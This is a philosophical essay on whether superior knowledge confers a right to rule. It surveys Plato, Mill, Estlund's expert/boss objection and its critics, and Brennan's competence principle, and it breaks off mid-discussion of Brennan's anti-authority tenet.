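# Whether Superior Knowledge Confers a Right to Rule Others

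## The difference between knowing best and having a right to rule

Some people understand public affairs better than others, but whether this gives them a right to govern the others is one of the oldest disputes in political philosophy. A system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence is usually called *epistocracy*, from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge. As Viehoff observes in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), most people oppose epistocracy and think superior knowledge does not justify political authority. It is harder to explain why it doesn't. In much of ordinary life, superior knowledge does seem to justify authority. Passengers let the pilot fly the plane, and surgeons don't put their decisions to a vote.

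Medicine, though, gives experts less power than the comparison suggests. Suppose a surgeon knows that a man with gangrene in one foot will probably die without an amputation. He listens, understands her and refuses. She can go over the evidence again or bring in a colleague, but she may not sedate him and operate. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person is able to decide, and it forbids anyone to treat him as unable merely because his decision is unwise. If he does lack capacity, others may decide for him in his best interests, but capacity depends on whether he can make the decision, not on how much more the surgeon knows about gangrene. Her right to operate comes mainly from his consent and not from her expertise, as Estlund (2008) says of doctors generally in *Democratic Authority*.

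To operate anyway would be *paternalism*, which is interfering with people without their consent for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds that interference is paternalist only if the sole reason for it is the belief that it will benefit the person. Some people who object to paternalism still accept a mild form, called *soft* paternalism, which would let a bystander stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge for long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander has to let him go. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Only a hard paternalist could defend operating on a patient who has understood the prognosis and said no.

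### Four things an expert might have

The surgeon has a *claim to be believed*. When she gives a prognosis, her word is a reason for the patient to accept it, even if he cannot follow the pathology. Philosophers call this epistemic or theoretical authority, and a doctor's diagnosis is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). She also has a *claim to be consulted*, though consulting her does not commit anyone to agreeing with her. It would be careless of a patient to refuse treatment without hearing her out, or of a health minister to risk other people's lives by closing a hospital without asking a single doctor.

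Neither claim entitles her to operate. For that she would need *permission to coerce*. In politics this is called *legitimacy*, the moral permissibility of enforcing decisions by coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* attributes this sense of the word to the political philosopher John Rawls, while other writers tie legitimacy to a duty to obey.

*Practical authority* is the power to place others under a duty to do what one directs. A speed limit shows how this differs from good advice. A traffic engineer who works out that 55 miles an hour is the safest speed for a road has found a reason to drive at 55 that existed before she told anyone. When a legislature with authority sets the limit at 55, drivers acquire a new duty. If it had chosen 50, they would have had a duty to keep to 50. The legislature's directive gives drivers a reason that theorists call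 content-independent, because it depends on who issued the directive and not on its merits.

Permission to coerce people is different from practical authority, which is the power to put them under an obligation, though states usually have both and the two are easily confused. Nurses may restrain a delirious patient who is tearing out his drip, but nobody thinks that this puts him under an obligation. A climber who has promised to follow a guide's instructions is obliged to follow them, but the guide may not beat him into obeying. Estlund applies the distinction to taxes. If the state's demand for money has no tendency to make anyone morally required to pay, the state lacks authority in that case. If it would be wrong to jail people for not paying, the state acts illegitimately when it jails them. A *right to rule* in the fullest sense includes both the permission and the power, and also means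 that subjects owe their obedience to the ruler.

A patient can give a surgeon permission to operate by signing a consent form, but most citizens have never signed anything similar for their government. John Locke suggested in the seventeenth century that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. David Hume answered that a man carried onto a ship does not accept the captain's command merely by declining to jump into a stormy sea. Hume's answer is not decisive, since soldiers who promise to lay down their arms to save their lives still seem bound by the promise. But it does make consent look like a weak basis for the authority of most actual governments, and people have long been tempted to appeal to expertise instead.

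### The argument in three premises

Estlund, who rejects the argument for epistocracy, has also given it its clearest statement. It rests on three premises, which he calls tenets:

1. **Truth.** There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
2. **Knowledge.** Some people, relatively few, know those standards better than others do.
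3. **Authority.** Their better knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over the others.

Only the authority tenet is about power. His earlier paper, *Making truth safe for democracy*, gives a weaker version of that tenet, in which such knowledge is a strong moral reason for the knowers to hold power. This version is easier to believe, but other reasons can outweigh a strong reason, so it does not amount to a right to rule.

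Someone who denies the truth tenet has to hold that political decisions can be better or worse only in how people reached them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter came close to this view when he declared that there is no such thing as the common good. The view implies that people who campaign for civil rights laws are confused, because they generally think that the laws are just and that legislators should pass them for that reason. The truth tenet is compatible with the position of some moral philosophers that moral statements express attitudes and do not describe facts. These philosophers can still say that racial discrimination is unjust, and Estlund asks for no more truth than that. In his minimal sense, "discrimination is unjust" is true if and only if discrimination is unjust.

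The knowledge tenet is a modest claim, though it looks more open to attack. Socrates rejected it. He thought that the wise have a special claim to rule, but denied that anyone was wise in the way required. Yet the tenet requires only that some people know more than others, not that they are infallible, and it can be true even if no two people agree on who the knowers are. Anyone who thinks that some voters or ministers have markedly worse judgement than others already accepts it. Human equality is no objection to it, because people who believe in equal respect have never supposed that upbringing and schooling leave everyone's judgement equally good. Nor do the knowers need to be unusually virtuous. If they mean as well as the typical citizen, and the typical citizen leans towards the good, their extra knowledge should do some good.

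Estlund attacks the remaining tenet, the authority tenet, on the ground that being correct does not make anyone boss. In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Lippert-Rasmussen raises a different objection, that the options open to a government may depend on who is choosing. To use invented numbers, if experts rule and the public resents it and cooperates grudgingly, the best available policy might be worth 6, and the experts will find it. If citizens rule and cooperate more willingly, policies worth up to 9 might become available, and citizens who choose one worth only 7 still do better than the experts. This argument shows that expertise does not always warrant power, but it does not apply where the options are the same whoever decides.

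### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

The classical source for the idea that those who know should rule is Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates describes a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than anyone in the crew but rather deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, raid the stores and sail on drunk, and they praise whoever helped them seize the ship as a fine seaman. They dismiss the man who has studied the stars and the winds as a useless stargazer.

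The stargazer is the philosopher and the ship is the state. Much of the passage explains why philosophers have a reputation for uselessness, which Socrates blames on the people who will not use them. But it also contains the authority tenet, because the true pilot is to steer whether or not the others like it. Socrates then adds a comparison with medicine: a sick man, rich or poor, must go to the physician, and people who need governing should likewise go to someone able to govern. This comparison helps him less than he supposes, because a patient who goes to a physician has asked for treatment, and it gives the physician no power over a patient who stays at home.

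The ship is a better analogy than the doctor, because a sailor who grabs the helm risks everyone's life, while a patient who refuses an amputation risks only his own. One can still object that a navigator knows how to reach a port but not which port to choose. Plato would not accept that limit on his philosopher, who is supposed to know both what is good and how to achieve it. But knowledge of what is good is the kind people are least willing to credit to one another.

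In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill also built his case on the fact that national affairs are joint concerns. He accepts the point of the doctor case, that in a matter concerning only one of two people, that person may follow his own opinion, "however much wiser the other may be than himself". But where a matter concerns both, one of them has to give way, and Mill asks whether it would be a greater injustice for the better judgement to yield to the worse or the worse to the better. Anyone who hopes to refute epistocracy with the doctor case alone therefore faces a serious obstacle, because a right to refuse surgery does not establish a right to an equal vote without further argument.

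Mill's remedy was *plural voting*. Nearly every adult would have one vote, and people of proven mental superiority would have two or more. Since Britain had no trustworthy system of general examinations, he proposed to judge superiority partly by occupation, ranking a foreman above an ordinary labourer and a banker above a tradesman, provided the person had done the work for about three years. University graduates and members of the learned professions would also qualify. He rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes, except as a temporary measure, and wanted voluntary examinations through which even the poorest person could earn them. He would have denied any vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, who paid no taxes, or who had received parish relief (public aid to the poor) within the previous five years or so.

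Many scholars have read Mill's plural voting as a stopgap on the way to equal votes. Miller disagrees in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015), and Mill's text seems to support him. Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle because it teaches citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. But he also insists that the extra votes must never allow the educated to outweigh the rest of the community, since people stop listening to reasons when nobody can resist them. He thought the best position for any class is to be strong enough to make reason prevail but "not strong enough to prevail against reason". Someone who held only the authority tenet would have no use for such a limit. At home, Mill wanted the knowledgeable to have a larger say but not to rule. He dropped this restraint for India and for the peoples he called "barbarians".

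### Results and procedures

Plato and Mill argue largely on *instrumental* grounds, judging a distribution of political power by its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that this is the only way to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* reports his reasoning that political power is power over other people, and that only the protection of their interests or rights can justify having it, so the quality of the outcomes has to settle who gets it. But one could agree that power over others must serve their interests and still think that serving their interests is not enough to justify it.

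Defenders of democracy also argue from results. The economist Amartya Sen observed in 1999 that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The reason is that politicians who need votes have an incentive to notice hunger. Another argument is mathematical and goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If three voters choose independently between two options and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time, and the figure climbs towards certainty as more such voters join. Real voters share newspapers and prejudices, so their errors are not independent, and the theorem gives much weaker support to actual elections. John Dewey's argument does not assume independent voters. He thought that even experts who know best how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the trouble lies, which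 gives the public as well as the experts a claim to be consulted.

*Procedural* views judge political power by how people make decisions. Peter Singer argues that when people disagree about how to arrange their shared life, each is in a sense claiming to be dictator over it, and that giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise among those claims. If that is what justifies democracy, it hardly matters that one of the parties knows more. Estlund replies that a coin toss is also fair, since it gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, namely none, and it costs far less than an election. Almost nobody would accept government by coin toss, so people must expect voters to do at least somewhat better than chance, which means that the quality of decisions matters too. Many positions combine concern for fair procedure with concern for good decisions. Mill, who cared about good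 government, also says that denying someone a voice in affairs that concern him as much as anyone is a personal injustice, apart from its effects, unless it prevents some greater evil.

The idea of *public reason* sets a different condition, that the rules of common life must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it between consent and truth. People need not have agreed to a rule, but it is not enough for the rule to be correct; it must rest on considerations they could reasonably accept. This condition reflects the view that people who reason well under good conditions will still hold different religions and moralities, so the truth of a doctrine does not by itself justify imposing it on those who reasonably doubt it. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, have questioned whether there is any stable position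 between consent and truth. If there is, an epistocrat must justify both the laws he would make and his claim to know better to the people he means to govern.

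## Estlund's objection that expertise makes no one boss

Estlund builds his case against epistocracy on this demand for justification. He grants the truth and knowledge tenets but rejects the step from them to power, which he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. His reply to anyone who takes that step is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He published the argument in a 2003 essay, *Why Not Epistocracy?*, and reworked it as a chapter of *Democratic Authority*.

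### The missing premise

In 2006 Estlund argued the point with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online magazine. Caplan opened by claiming that voters are irrational as well as ignorant. He argued that an individual voter loses almost nothing by believing something false about trade, so voters believe what they find appealing, and the resulting policies harm everyone. He wanted less democracy and more reliance on markets, and the discussion soon turned to giving economists more power, through extra votes or a panel that could review legislation.

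Estlund answered by writing out the inference he thought lay behind such proposals: "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The second sentence doesn't follow from the first without another premise, because the first is not about ruling. The obvious candidate is that whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws. Estlund tested this premise by replacing the economists with Catholics. If Catholics are right about what the laws should be, the premise gives them a right to rule over Protestants, Jews and atheists. The legitimacy of a Catholic government would then depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, they could settle that question by themselves. Most people would reject this result even if they supposed the Catholics were right, and the same argument is no better when made for economists.

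A defender of the economists might answer that outsiders can check economic claims against evidence, which they cannot do with revelation. The difference is real, but relying on it concedes most of what Estlund wants, because it makes the right to rule depend on what the ruled have reason to believe about their rulers rather than on the rulers' knowledge alone.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, doubts that "fallacy" is the right word. Once the epistocrat states the missing premise, the reasoning is valid, and the only remaining dispute is whether the premise is true. This seems correct, so Estlund must do more than point out that a premise is missing. He needs a theory of what justifies power to show that no good premise could fill the gap.

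Caplan complained that a majority bosses people about just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed. In *On Bosses*, published in Cato Unbound, he explained that some people do have a good answer to his question, but that "because I know best" is not one, even if the speaker is the Pope or Estlund's mother and really does know best. Caplan replied, also in Cato Unbound, that "because I know best", when accurate, seemed to him a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

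If those were the only two answers, Caplan might well be right, since being outnumbered is not much of a reason to obey. But Estlund doesn't think numbers make a majority boss either. He thinks a majority's decision can bind people because it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance and that one can defend without telling anybody that their neighbours are fitter to rule. Caplan suspected that this defence was circular and that its real standard was popularity.

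### Who has to be able to accept it

In place of the missing premise, Estlund proposes the *qualified acceptability requirement*. Nobody may hold coercive power over others unless there is a justification for it that is acceptable to every qualified point of view. Estlund uses "qualified" as a deliberately neutral substitute for Rawls's word "reasonable". A single possible qualified objection defeats a justification, even if nobody raises it. The requirement is only a necessary condition, so a government that meets it might still be illegitimate for another reason.

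Any constitution that gives power to the wise must specify who they are, such as graduates, economists or bishops. Its justification must then include the claim that these people judge political questions better than the rest. Estlund calls such a ranking an *invidious comparison*. The ranking may be accurate, but he thinks a sane and decent person could doubt it for any group an epistocrat might name, and a premise that such a person could doubt cannot be used to justify power over them. This objection to epistocracy does not refute the knowledge tenet, but the tenet doesn't identify the wise, so it doesn't help anyone draft an electoral law.

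Estlund argues that some points of view must be disqualified, because if every possible objection counted, no law could ever pass. Someone could always object to votes for black people on the ground that they are hostile aliens from another planet. A more modest proposal would count every objection that somebody actually holds. Estlund takes this seriously because sexual consent works that way, where a refusal stands even if the reasons for it are foolish. He notes that the proposal is compatible with his own requirement, which doesn't say that actual objections are harmless, but he admits to assuming without argument that the proposal is false. If it were true, hardly any government would be legitimate, and an epistocracy wouldn't be either.

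Other critics think the requirement counts too many objections, because it lets mistaken people defeat a justification whose premises are true. Estlund's example is compulsory Bible study. Suppose that Christianity is true and supremely important, and that public schools, backed by the force of the state, should teach supremely important truths. It follows that public schools should teach Christianity. An atheist can't rebut this by denying Christianity, because the example assumes it is true. Estlund answers that the premise about schools may be false, and that anyone who cares about truth should care about that too. That premise is a claim about when people may coerce one another, which the truth of Christianity doesn't settle.

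He acknowledges that this does not prove the premise false. The positive argument for the requirement therefore rests largely on examples such as the Catholics, where most readers already share his verdict. He offers little to persuade someone who would be content to see the true church govern everybody.

#### The requirement's own test

The requirement that principles used to justify power be acceptable to every qualified point of view is itself such a principle, so it must meet its own standard. This is not paradoxical, just as a rule that all rules must be posted on the noticeboard can itself be posted. The difficulty is that qualified people must then agree about who is qualified, and a great many groups could reach such agreement among themselves. The members of a small religious sect (Estlund uses the Branch Davidians) might all hold that only their own members' acceptance matters,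 and so endorse their own standing as readily as reasonable citizens endorse theirs.

Since self-endorsement cannot pick out the right group, Estlund concludes that the requirement must be true as well as acceptable. This conflicts with a common reading of Rawls, on which political philosophy should not appeal to truth. Estlund then counts people as qualified only if they accept the requirement, so no qualified person rejects it.

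This is consistent, but it disqualifies by definition even a thoughtful epistocrat who rejects the requirement. Estlund says that "qualified" is a technical term and that we shouldn't expect it to match what we ordinarily call reasonable. Even so, he cannot expect the definition to persuade the epistocrat, who will want to know why the requirement is true.

#### How wrong a majority can be

Estlund gives no general account of which views disqualify people and instead judges case by case. He disqualifies Nazis and people who think their race has a right to rule other races, but generally not people with false religious beliefs. On Cato Unbound, Caplan challenged him on this, describing the average American's economic views as "at least moderately crazy and vicious" and asking how incorrect a majority could get before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to be boss.

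Estlund's book gives part of an answer. Whether an objection counts does not depend on how many people, if any, hold it, so the charge of circularity fails. An ordinary mistake about tariffs does not disqualify anyone either, since Estlund expects many qualified views to be false. But he gives no general account of where the line between qualified and unqualified views falls, so Caplan's question about how far this tolerance extends has no precise answer.

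Lippert-Rasmussen pursues this point by imagining a country in which almost everyone is a Nazi. The few who are not know better than the rest. The Nazis will deny this, but their denial carries no weight, so the requirement does not stop the few from ruling. Estlund is not committed to saying that the few have a right to rule, because meeting the requirement is not sufficient for such a right. Still, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this makes Estlund an epistocrat of a sort, who disagrees with his fellow epistocrats about whose views count. That seems a little too strong. When Estlund disqualifies a point of view, he denies that its objections have any force against a justification, but he does not thereby take away its holder's vote. The example does show, however, that his argument does not rule out epistocracy in every possible society.

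### Biases that nobody has found yet

Estlund's objection depends on whether people can reasonably doubt the experts. It is easy to doubt a pope or a philosopher king. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a harder case, especially since Estlund concedes that nobody could reasonably deny that, other things being equal, a well-educated population will rule itself more wisely than a badly educated one. It seems to follow that if only some people are well educated, they should have a larger say.

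Estlund replies with the *demographic objection*, which holds that the educated part of a population may have other traits that do more harm than their education does good. Suppose the people who sought an education were more racist than average and remained so afterwards. Even if education improved the judgement of every one of them, as a group they might still judge worse than the general public. The worry is plausible because universities in many countries long admitted mostly men, and mostly people from particular races and classes.

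An epistocrat can try to correct for this by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund acknowledged on Cato Unbound that Caplan had controlled for factors of this kind in his own research. If critics then raise religion or sexual orientation, the epistocrat can adjust the sample again. But a critic may still suspect that it contains too many racists or sexists, which may be impossible to measure in practice. Estlund calls traits of this kind *empirically latent*. Another critic may have no particular bias in mind but suspect that there is probably another, given how earlier schemes for privileging some citizens turned out. Estlund calls such suspected traits *conjectural*. As he told Caplan, it is "often hasty to suppose that history is over". He says that the suspicion is neither crazy nor vicious, though he does not claim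 that it is correct. He asks on what other ground anyone could dismiss it.

One of Estlund's examples is the literacy tests that Southern US states once imposed on voters. By keeping poor black citizens from voting, the tests removed a perspective that mattered for judging one of the worst injustices of the time. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), calls the example a straw man. The people who wrote the tests made them so hard that any applicant would have struggled, because they wanted to exclude black voters, not measure reading. The tests are therefore poor evidence about the biases of literate people and better evidence that those in power may abuse the authority to decide who counts as competent. That risk also gives people a reason to doubt any new test of competence.

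#### The same doubt about everyone

Lippert-Rasmussen observes that hidden traits could just as well be good. Some studies find less racial prejudice and xenophobia among more educated people. If that is generally true, correcting for it would strengthen Mill's case. The epistocrat could also show citizens the evidence, which would make it harder for them to keep objecting.

His more serious criticism of the conjectural version of the doubt is that we can't rule out an undiscovered bias in a group of graduates, but we can't rule one out in the whole electorate either. Whole electorates have sometimes been more prejudiced than their educated minorities. A society has to give its citizens either equal or unequal votes, so an objection that applies equally to both is no reason to prefer one of them. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this the *coherence requirement* on objections.

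Nearly every democracy also denies the vote to children. One could suspect that adult voters will spend too much on the diseases of old age and too little on schools, and will set speed limits too high. Estlund doesn't seem to want children to vote, but if possible biases among graduates are enough reason to reject Mill's argument, it is unclear why possible biases among adults are not enough reason to reject the voting age. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, Estlund mentions this problem in his 2003 essay but doesn't answer it.

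Mulligan reaches a similar conclusion through what he calls the *viability constraint*, which holds that an objection to one form of government fails if it would also rule out every other plausible form. He then constructs a demographic objection to democracy. He grants that crowds have the advantage Condorcet described. If each voter has a 52 percent chance of being right, and the voters err independently, an electorate of more than 2,633 will outperform a despot who is right 98 percent of the time. But one can still reasonably suspect that real voters' biases cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites Caplan's research, which found that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies in which racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. This is much more evidence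 than Estlund requires of someone who suspects the educated of bias. Mulligan argues that if Estlund's standard of reasonable doubt rules out epistocracy, it also rules out democracy.

These criticisms seriously weaken the purely conjectural doubt. If a doubt needs no evidence, it can be raised against any government, and if it does need evidence, the epistocrat can hope to answer it with better evidence. It is also not obvious that such doubts would stay reasonable if the gap in ability were far larger than the one between graduates and other people, as it might be between humans and an advanced AI.

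Estlund's appeal to history is stronger because it concerns ranking schemes in particular. People who have ranked their fellow citizens have often ranked them wrongly and to their own advantage. Mulligan also responds to this argument with a parody, which he himself calls a bad argument. It says that democracies have wrongly denied the vote to one group after another, so they may be wrongly excluding some group now, such as children or felons. Even if the parody were a good argument, it would support giving more people the vote, which does little to support epistocracy.

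### Whether equal votes need less defence

Estlund answers the charge that his standard also condemns democracy. He accepts that democracy needs a justification, since on every issue the majority rules the minority. But he argues that unequal votes add a further relationship, in which some people are "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others", and that this relationship needs its own justification. If that justification fails, the inequality must be removed, leaving equal votes.

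In a village of nine people with one vote each, the four who lose a vote on a new bridge may be on the winning side next week. If the village's three graduates are instead given three votes each, they hold nine votes against six for everyone else and win whenever they agree, which is more power than Mill would have allowed them. One can defend equal votes to the other six villagers without claiming that the graduates are wiser, but an epistocratic defense of the extra votes depends on that claim.

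Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, denies that epistocracy involves any more authority than democracy. In the village, all nine people must pay the same bridge tax under either arrangement. The arrangements differ in how the villagers share the power to impose it. Quong argues that Estlund relies on an undefended presumption that equal shares of power need less justification than unequal ones. He thinks the presumption can be defended on grounds drawn from Rawls. But if Quong is right, the case against epistocracy depends heavily on a principle of equality, and the acceptability requirement is not enough by itself.

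Mulligan raises several objections to the same reply. He notes that Mill's scheme gives almost everyone a vote, so if universal suffrage is the default, Mill's scheme should have that status too. In his chapter on Mill, Estlund deals with this by extending the default to equal suffrage, for the same reason. Mulligan also says that citizens of a democracy already live under police officers and government agencies they do not control. Estlund could accept this. He is not sure he would reject the greater power of judges and legislators, or arrangements that give a voter in Rhode Island more weight than a voter in New York. None of these has to be justified by claiming that the people with more power are wiser.

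Estlund applies this standard even to arguments that would help his own side. Suppose a country lets its farmers vote in only half its elections, so that they have time to farm. Estlund won't object that the country is losing the special insight of rural people, because that too is an invidious comparison. For the same reason, he gives up the popular argument that victims of injustice know best what justice requires. He also doesn't claim to have shown that everyone's vote must count the same.

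Mulligan's best objection is that if coercive power must be justified, the default should be no government. Estlund's framework allows for this, because it requires democracy to be justified over anarchy. To meet that requirement, democracy must perform better than chance in the judgement of every qualified person. Estlund bases his case for this on the benefits of people thinking together, not on Condorcet's theorem. He proposes to judge governments mainly by whether they avoid six disasters that every qualified person would recognise: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He conjectures that a well-run democracy will do far better than chance at avoiding these, and that this supports expecting its decisions overall to be better than chance.

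That is a modest standard, and democracies plausibly meet it, but whether they do is an empirical question on which sensible people disagree. Someone who accepts Caplan's findings might think that voters do worse than chance on economic questions. Estlund has to say that no qualified person could believe this about democracy's record as a whole, but that a qualified person could believe graduates judge no better than the general public. Both claims may be true, but he has argued for them only in outline.

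### What can make someone boss

If knowing best does not make a person boss, and most citizens have never consented to their government, it is hard to see where anyone's authority could come from. Estlund answers with *normative consent*, the idea that a person can be under someone's authority without having agreed to it if it would have been wrong to refuse consent.

Estlund illustrates this with a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. If authority required actual consent, Joe would have no duty to obey her, and he would have escaped that duty by being despicable. Estlund finds that hard to believe. Most people think that consent is sometimes void, as when someone agrees to become a slave, and Estlund proposes that a refusal can be void too. Joe's refusal is wrong, so he has the duties he would have had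 if he had agreed.

These duties go beyond taking good advice. Suppose the attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages, and Joe correctly thinks it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund holds that Joe must still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. Her order binds him even when it is somewhat mistaken, so she has practical authority over him.

Her training is part of why it would be wrong to refuse her, so Estlund thinks expertise can contribute to authority, but only in the right circumstances. In her case, people are hurt and everyone on the scene already has a duty to help. The importance of a task is not enough by itself. If someone's religion were the true one, a temple to their god might be enormously valuable, but other people would do no wrong in declining to take orders on the building site.

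The attendant's knowledge is also mostly about how to help people, and nobody disputes that they need help. Estlund's rule against invidious comparisons covers only *normative* political wisdom, or knowledge of what ought to be done. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that it allows ranking people by other kinds of knowledge. An economist might hope to claim authority on that basis. Estlund answered on Cato Unbound that political decisions are usually moral decisions as well, so a group can know a great deal of economics without being especially qualified to make them.

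Unlike most citizens, Joe got the chance to refuse. Estlund thinks this makes no difference, because if a refusal would have been void, not being asked doesn't free anyone from the authority. A harder question is why consent matters at all, when the emergency and the attendant's training might seem to put Joe under her authority directly. Estlund replies that whether someone already has authority is a separate question from whether it would be wrong to refuse them new authority, and he leaves open that authority may have other sources too.

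Estlund also admits that he has no general test for when a wrongful refusal is void. It may be wrong to refuse to lend a friend your car, but the friend still may not take it. Sex likewise remains forbidden after a refusal, even a wrongful one. Yet if you never let your roommate play any music, Estlund thinks your refusals stop counting at some point. He suggests that authority may differ from the car and sex cases because it gives people duties without permitting anyone to interfere with them. So the attendant's authority over Joe does not imply that she may force him, and a government might likewise have authority without legitimacy.

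#### Juries without a law

To apply the idea to politics, Estlund imagines a community called Prejuria, which has well-known rules against crimes but no courts. Witnesses say they saw a shopkeeper, Prudence Powers, leaving the back of a rival's store just before it burned down. Her neighbours now shun her, and some attack her. In one version, the church fathers meet on Friday nights and announce on Saturday mornings who is to be punished. In another, a group of private citizens starts choosing panels of six people at random to hear both sides and decide.

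Nobody has authorised either group, but Estlund argues that the juries have authority and the church fathers do not. Ending vigilante justice is urgent, and no qualified person could doubt that a properly designed jury would do better than anarchy, so it would be wrong to refuse consent to the jury. But a qualified person could doubt that a small group of men who share one religion would do better than anarchy, and so could refuse them consent without doing wrong. He thinks democracy resembles the jury because it meets an urgent need for just laws, tends to do better than chance and does not rank the citizens. This is his full answer to Caplan, and it depends little on the size of the majority.

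Hall, in a dissertation at Arizona State University, thinks the theory may well support rule by the competent, because if people must consent to whatever solves an urgent moral problem, they should have to consent to the procedure that solves it best. Estlund can reply, as with the church fathers, that nobody has a duty to consent where they may reasonably doubt that the supposed experts would do better. But then normative consent gives him no separate argument against epistocracy, since his reply depends on the same judgement about reasonable doubt that Lippert-Rasmussen and Mulligan dispute.

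Some philosophers prefer to rely less on that judgement. Viehoff argues against expert rule without any acceptability requirement, by asking when obedience helps people act on their own reasons. Hall, on the other side, tries to make epistocracy acceptable by reducing the power of the ignorant. Jason Brennan had argued similarly in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that incompetence can be a reason to deny people power over others even if competence entitles nobody to it.

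## Brennan's case for rule by the competent

Brennan thinks the case for epistocracy can start from what incompetent people have no right to do, without the inference that Estlund rejects. He made the argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* and then at greater length in *Against Democracy* (2016). In *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022), Kogelmann calls this argument the most compelling defence of epistocracy but argues that nobody could put it into practice.

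### From a bad jury to a bad electorate

Suppose a jury convicts a man of murder after ignoring the evidence and refusing to read the transcript. Brennan thinks that the man has no duty to accept the verdict and that the state would wrong him by enforcing it, even if he is guilty. He says the same of a jury that relies on conspiracy theories and of one that convicts because it dislikes the defendant's religion. In the book, he adds a jury that tries hard but can't follow the case and a jury that takes a bribe. Pointing out that most juries are careful, or that this jury was careful in every other case, would not justify such a verdict, because the defendant can answer that this case decided his own life and freedom.

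From these examples Brennan derives the *competence principle*. Under the 2011 version, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The book weakens this to a presumption that doing so is unjust. The principle concerns how people reached a decision, not whether they got it right. Brennan defends it by appealing to risk. If a doctor chooses a drug by having a witch doctor read the letters in alphabet soup, and the soup happens to spell the right one, the doctor has still gambled with the patient's health. It would be intolerable if the doctor could also force the patient to take it.

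Governments, like juries, impose their decisions by force, and the stakes are often high. Bad monetary policy can turn a recession into a depression, and leaders who misrepresent intelligence can start a needless war. States already accept the principle to some extent, which is why judges must have law degrees. Brennan extends it from officials to the voters who choose them. A majority that picks a candidate at random, or out of racism, imposes a ruler on dissenters, children and foreign residents. His extreme example is the German vote for the Nazis, much of whose programme a reasonably well-informed person could have foreseen. He concludes that if defendants have a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and that universal suffrage violates this right.

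A single vote almost never changes the result, so one could accept all this and still deny that any individual voter wrongs anyone. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian Technocrats*, a review of the book, complains that Brennan treats voting as insignificant when it suits his argument but more often as powerful and dangerous. His answer is that a vote is a share of authority even if it makes no practical difference. If some of the jurors who convicted a black defendant turned out to be rabid racists, the verdict would lose its authority even if the other jurors were decent people.

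#### Where the analogy is weak

A murder trial always puts the defendant's liberty at stake, but the stakes of elections vary. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* gives a British example in which they were arguably as high. In the 2017 election, Labour promised to restore funding for health and social care, and the Conservatives did not. That August, after the vote, researchers linked earlier limits on this spending in England to nearly 45,000 more deaths than expected between 2012 and 2014. The paper grants that the example may exaggerate the influence of a vote. It proposes that voters need more competence when the stakes are higher, which suggests reducing the stakes instead of disenfranchising people. Where the parties are sound and the courts and the press are free, a bad choice does less damage, so voters need to know less.

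Jurors and voters also have different jobs. Jurors decide whether someone did something, under a standard of proof the court gives them, while voters choose goals as well as ways of reaching them. Two people who both understand a budget perfectly may vote differently because one cares more about the poor. Brennan could reply that a voter who chooses good goals and then votes for the party that will defeat those goals has still voted badly. That is true, but choosing how to reach a goal is only part of what voters do.

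The biggest difference between a jury and an electorate is what happens when one tries to correct for incompetence. A court can replace a bad jury, and the dismissed jurors lose nothing that matters to them. A state cannot replace its public, and the incompetent voters it disenfranchises go on living under its laws. Munn presses this point in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*. Brennan objects that incompetent voters deprive others of control over their own lives, but excluding those voters does the same to them. Brennan has to answer that nobody has a right to control others through the ballot, and that being ruled incompetently is worse than being ruled competently without a vote.

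### Taking power away without awarding it

Brennan responds to the expert/boss fallacy by replacing Estlund's authority tenet with an *anti-authority tenet*. It holds that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies not giving them political authority over others. It doesn't say that anybody else should have authority. When Caplan praised the argument on the blog Econlib (2011), a reader objected that Brennan had merely renamed the fallacy. Brennan answered in the comments that the authority tenet justifies power, while his own only undermines it.

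When a court takes away a drunk driver's licence, no other driver gains a right to give him orders. Taking away votes is different, because an election still has to produce a government. Suppose a village of nine finds six of its members incompetent and takes away their votes. The other three now set taxes for everyone. The anti-authority tenet explains why the six may not rule the other three, but it doesn't justify rule by the three.

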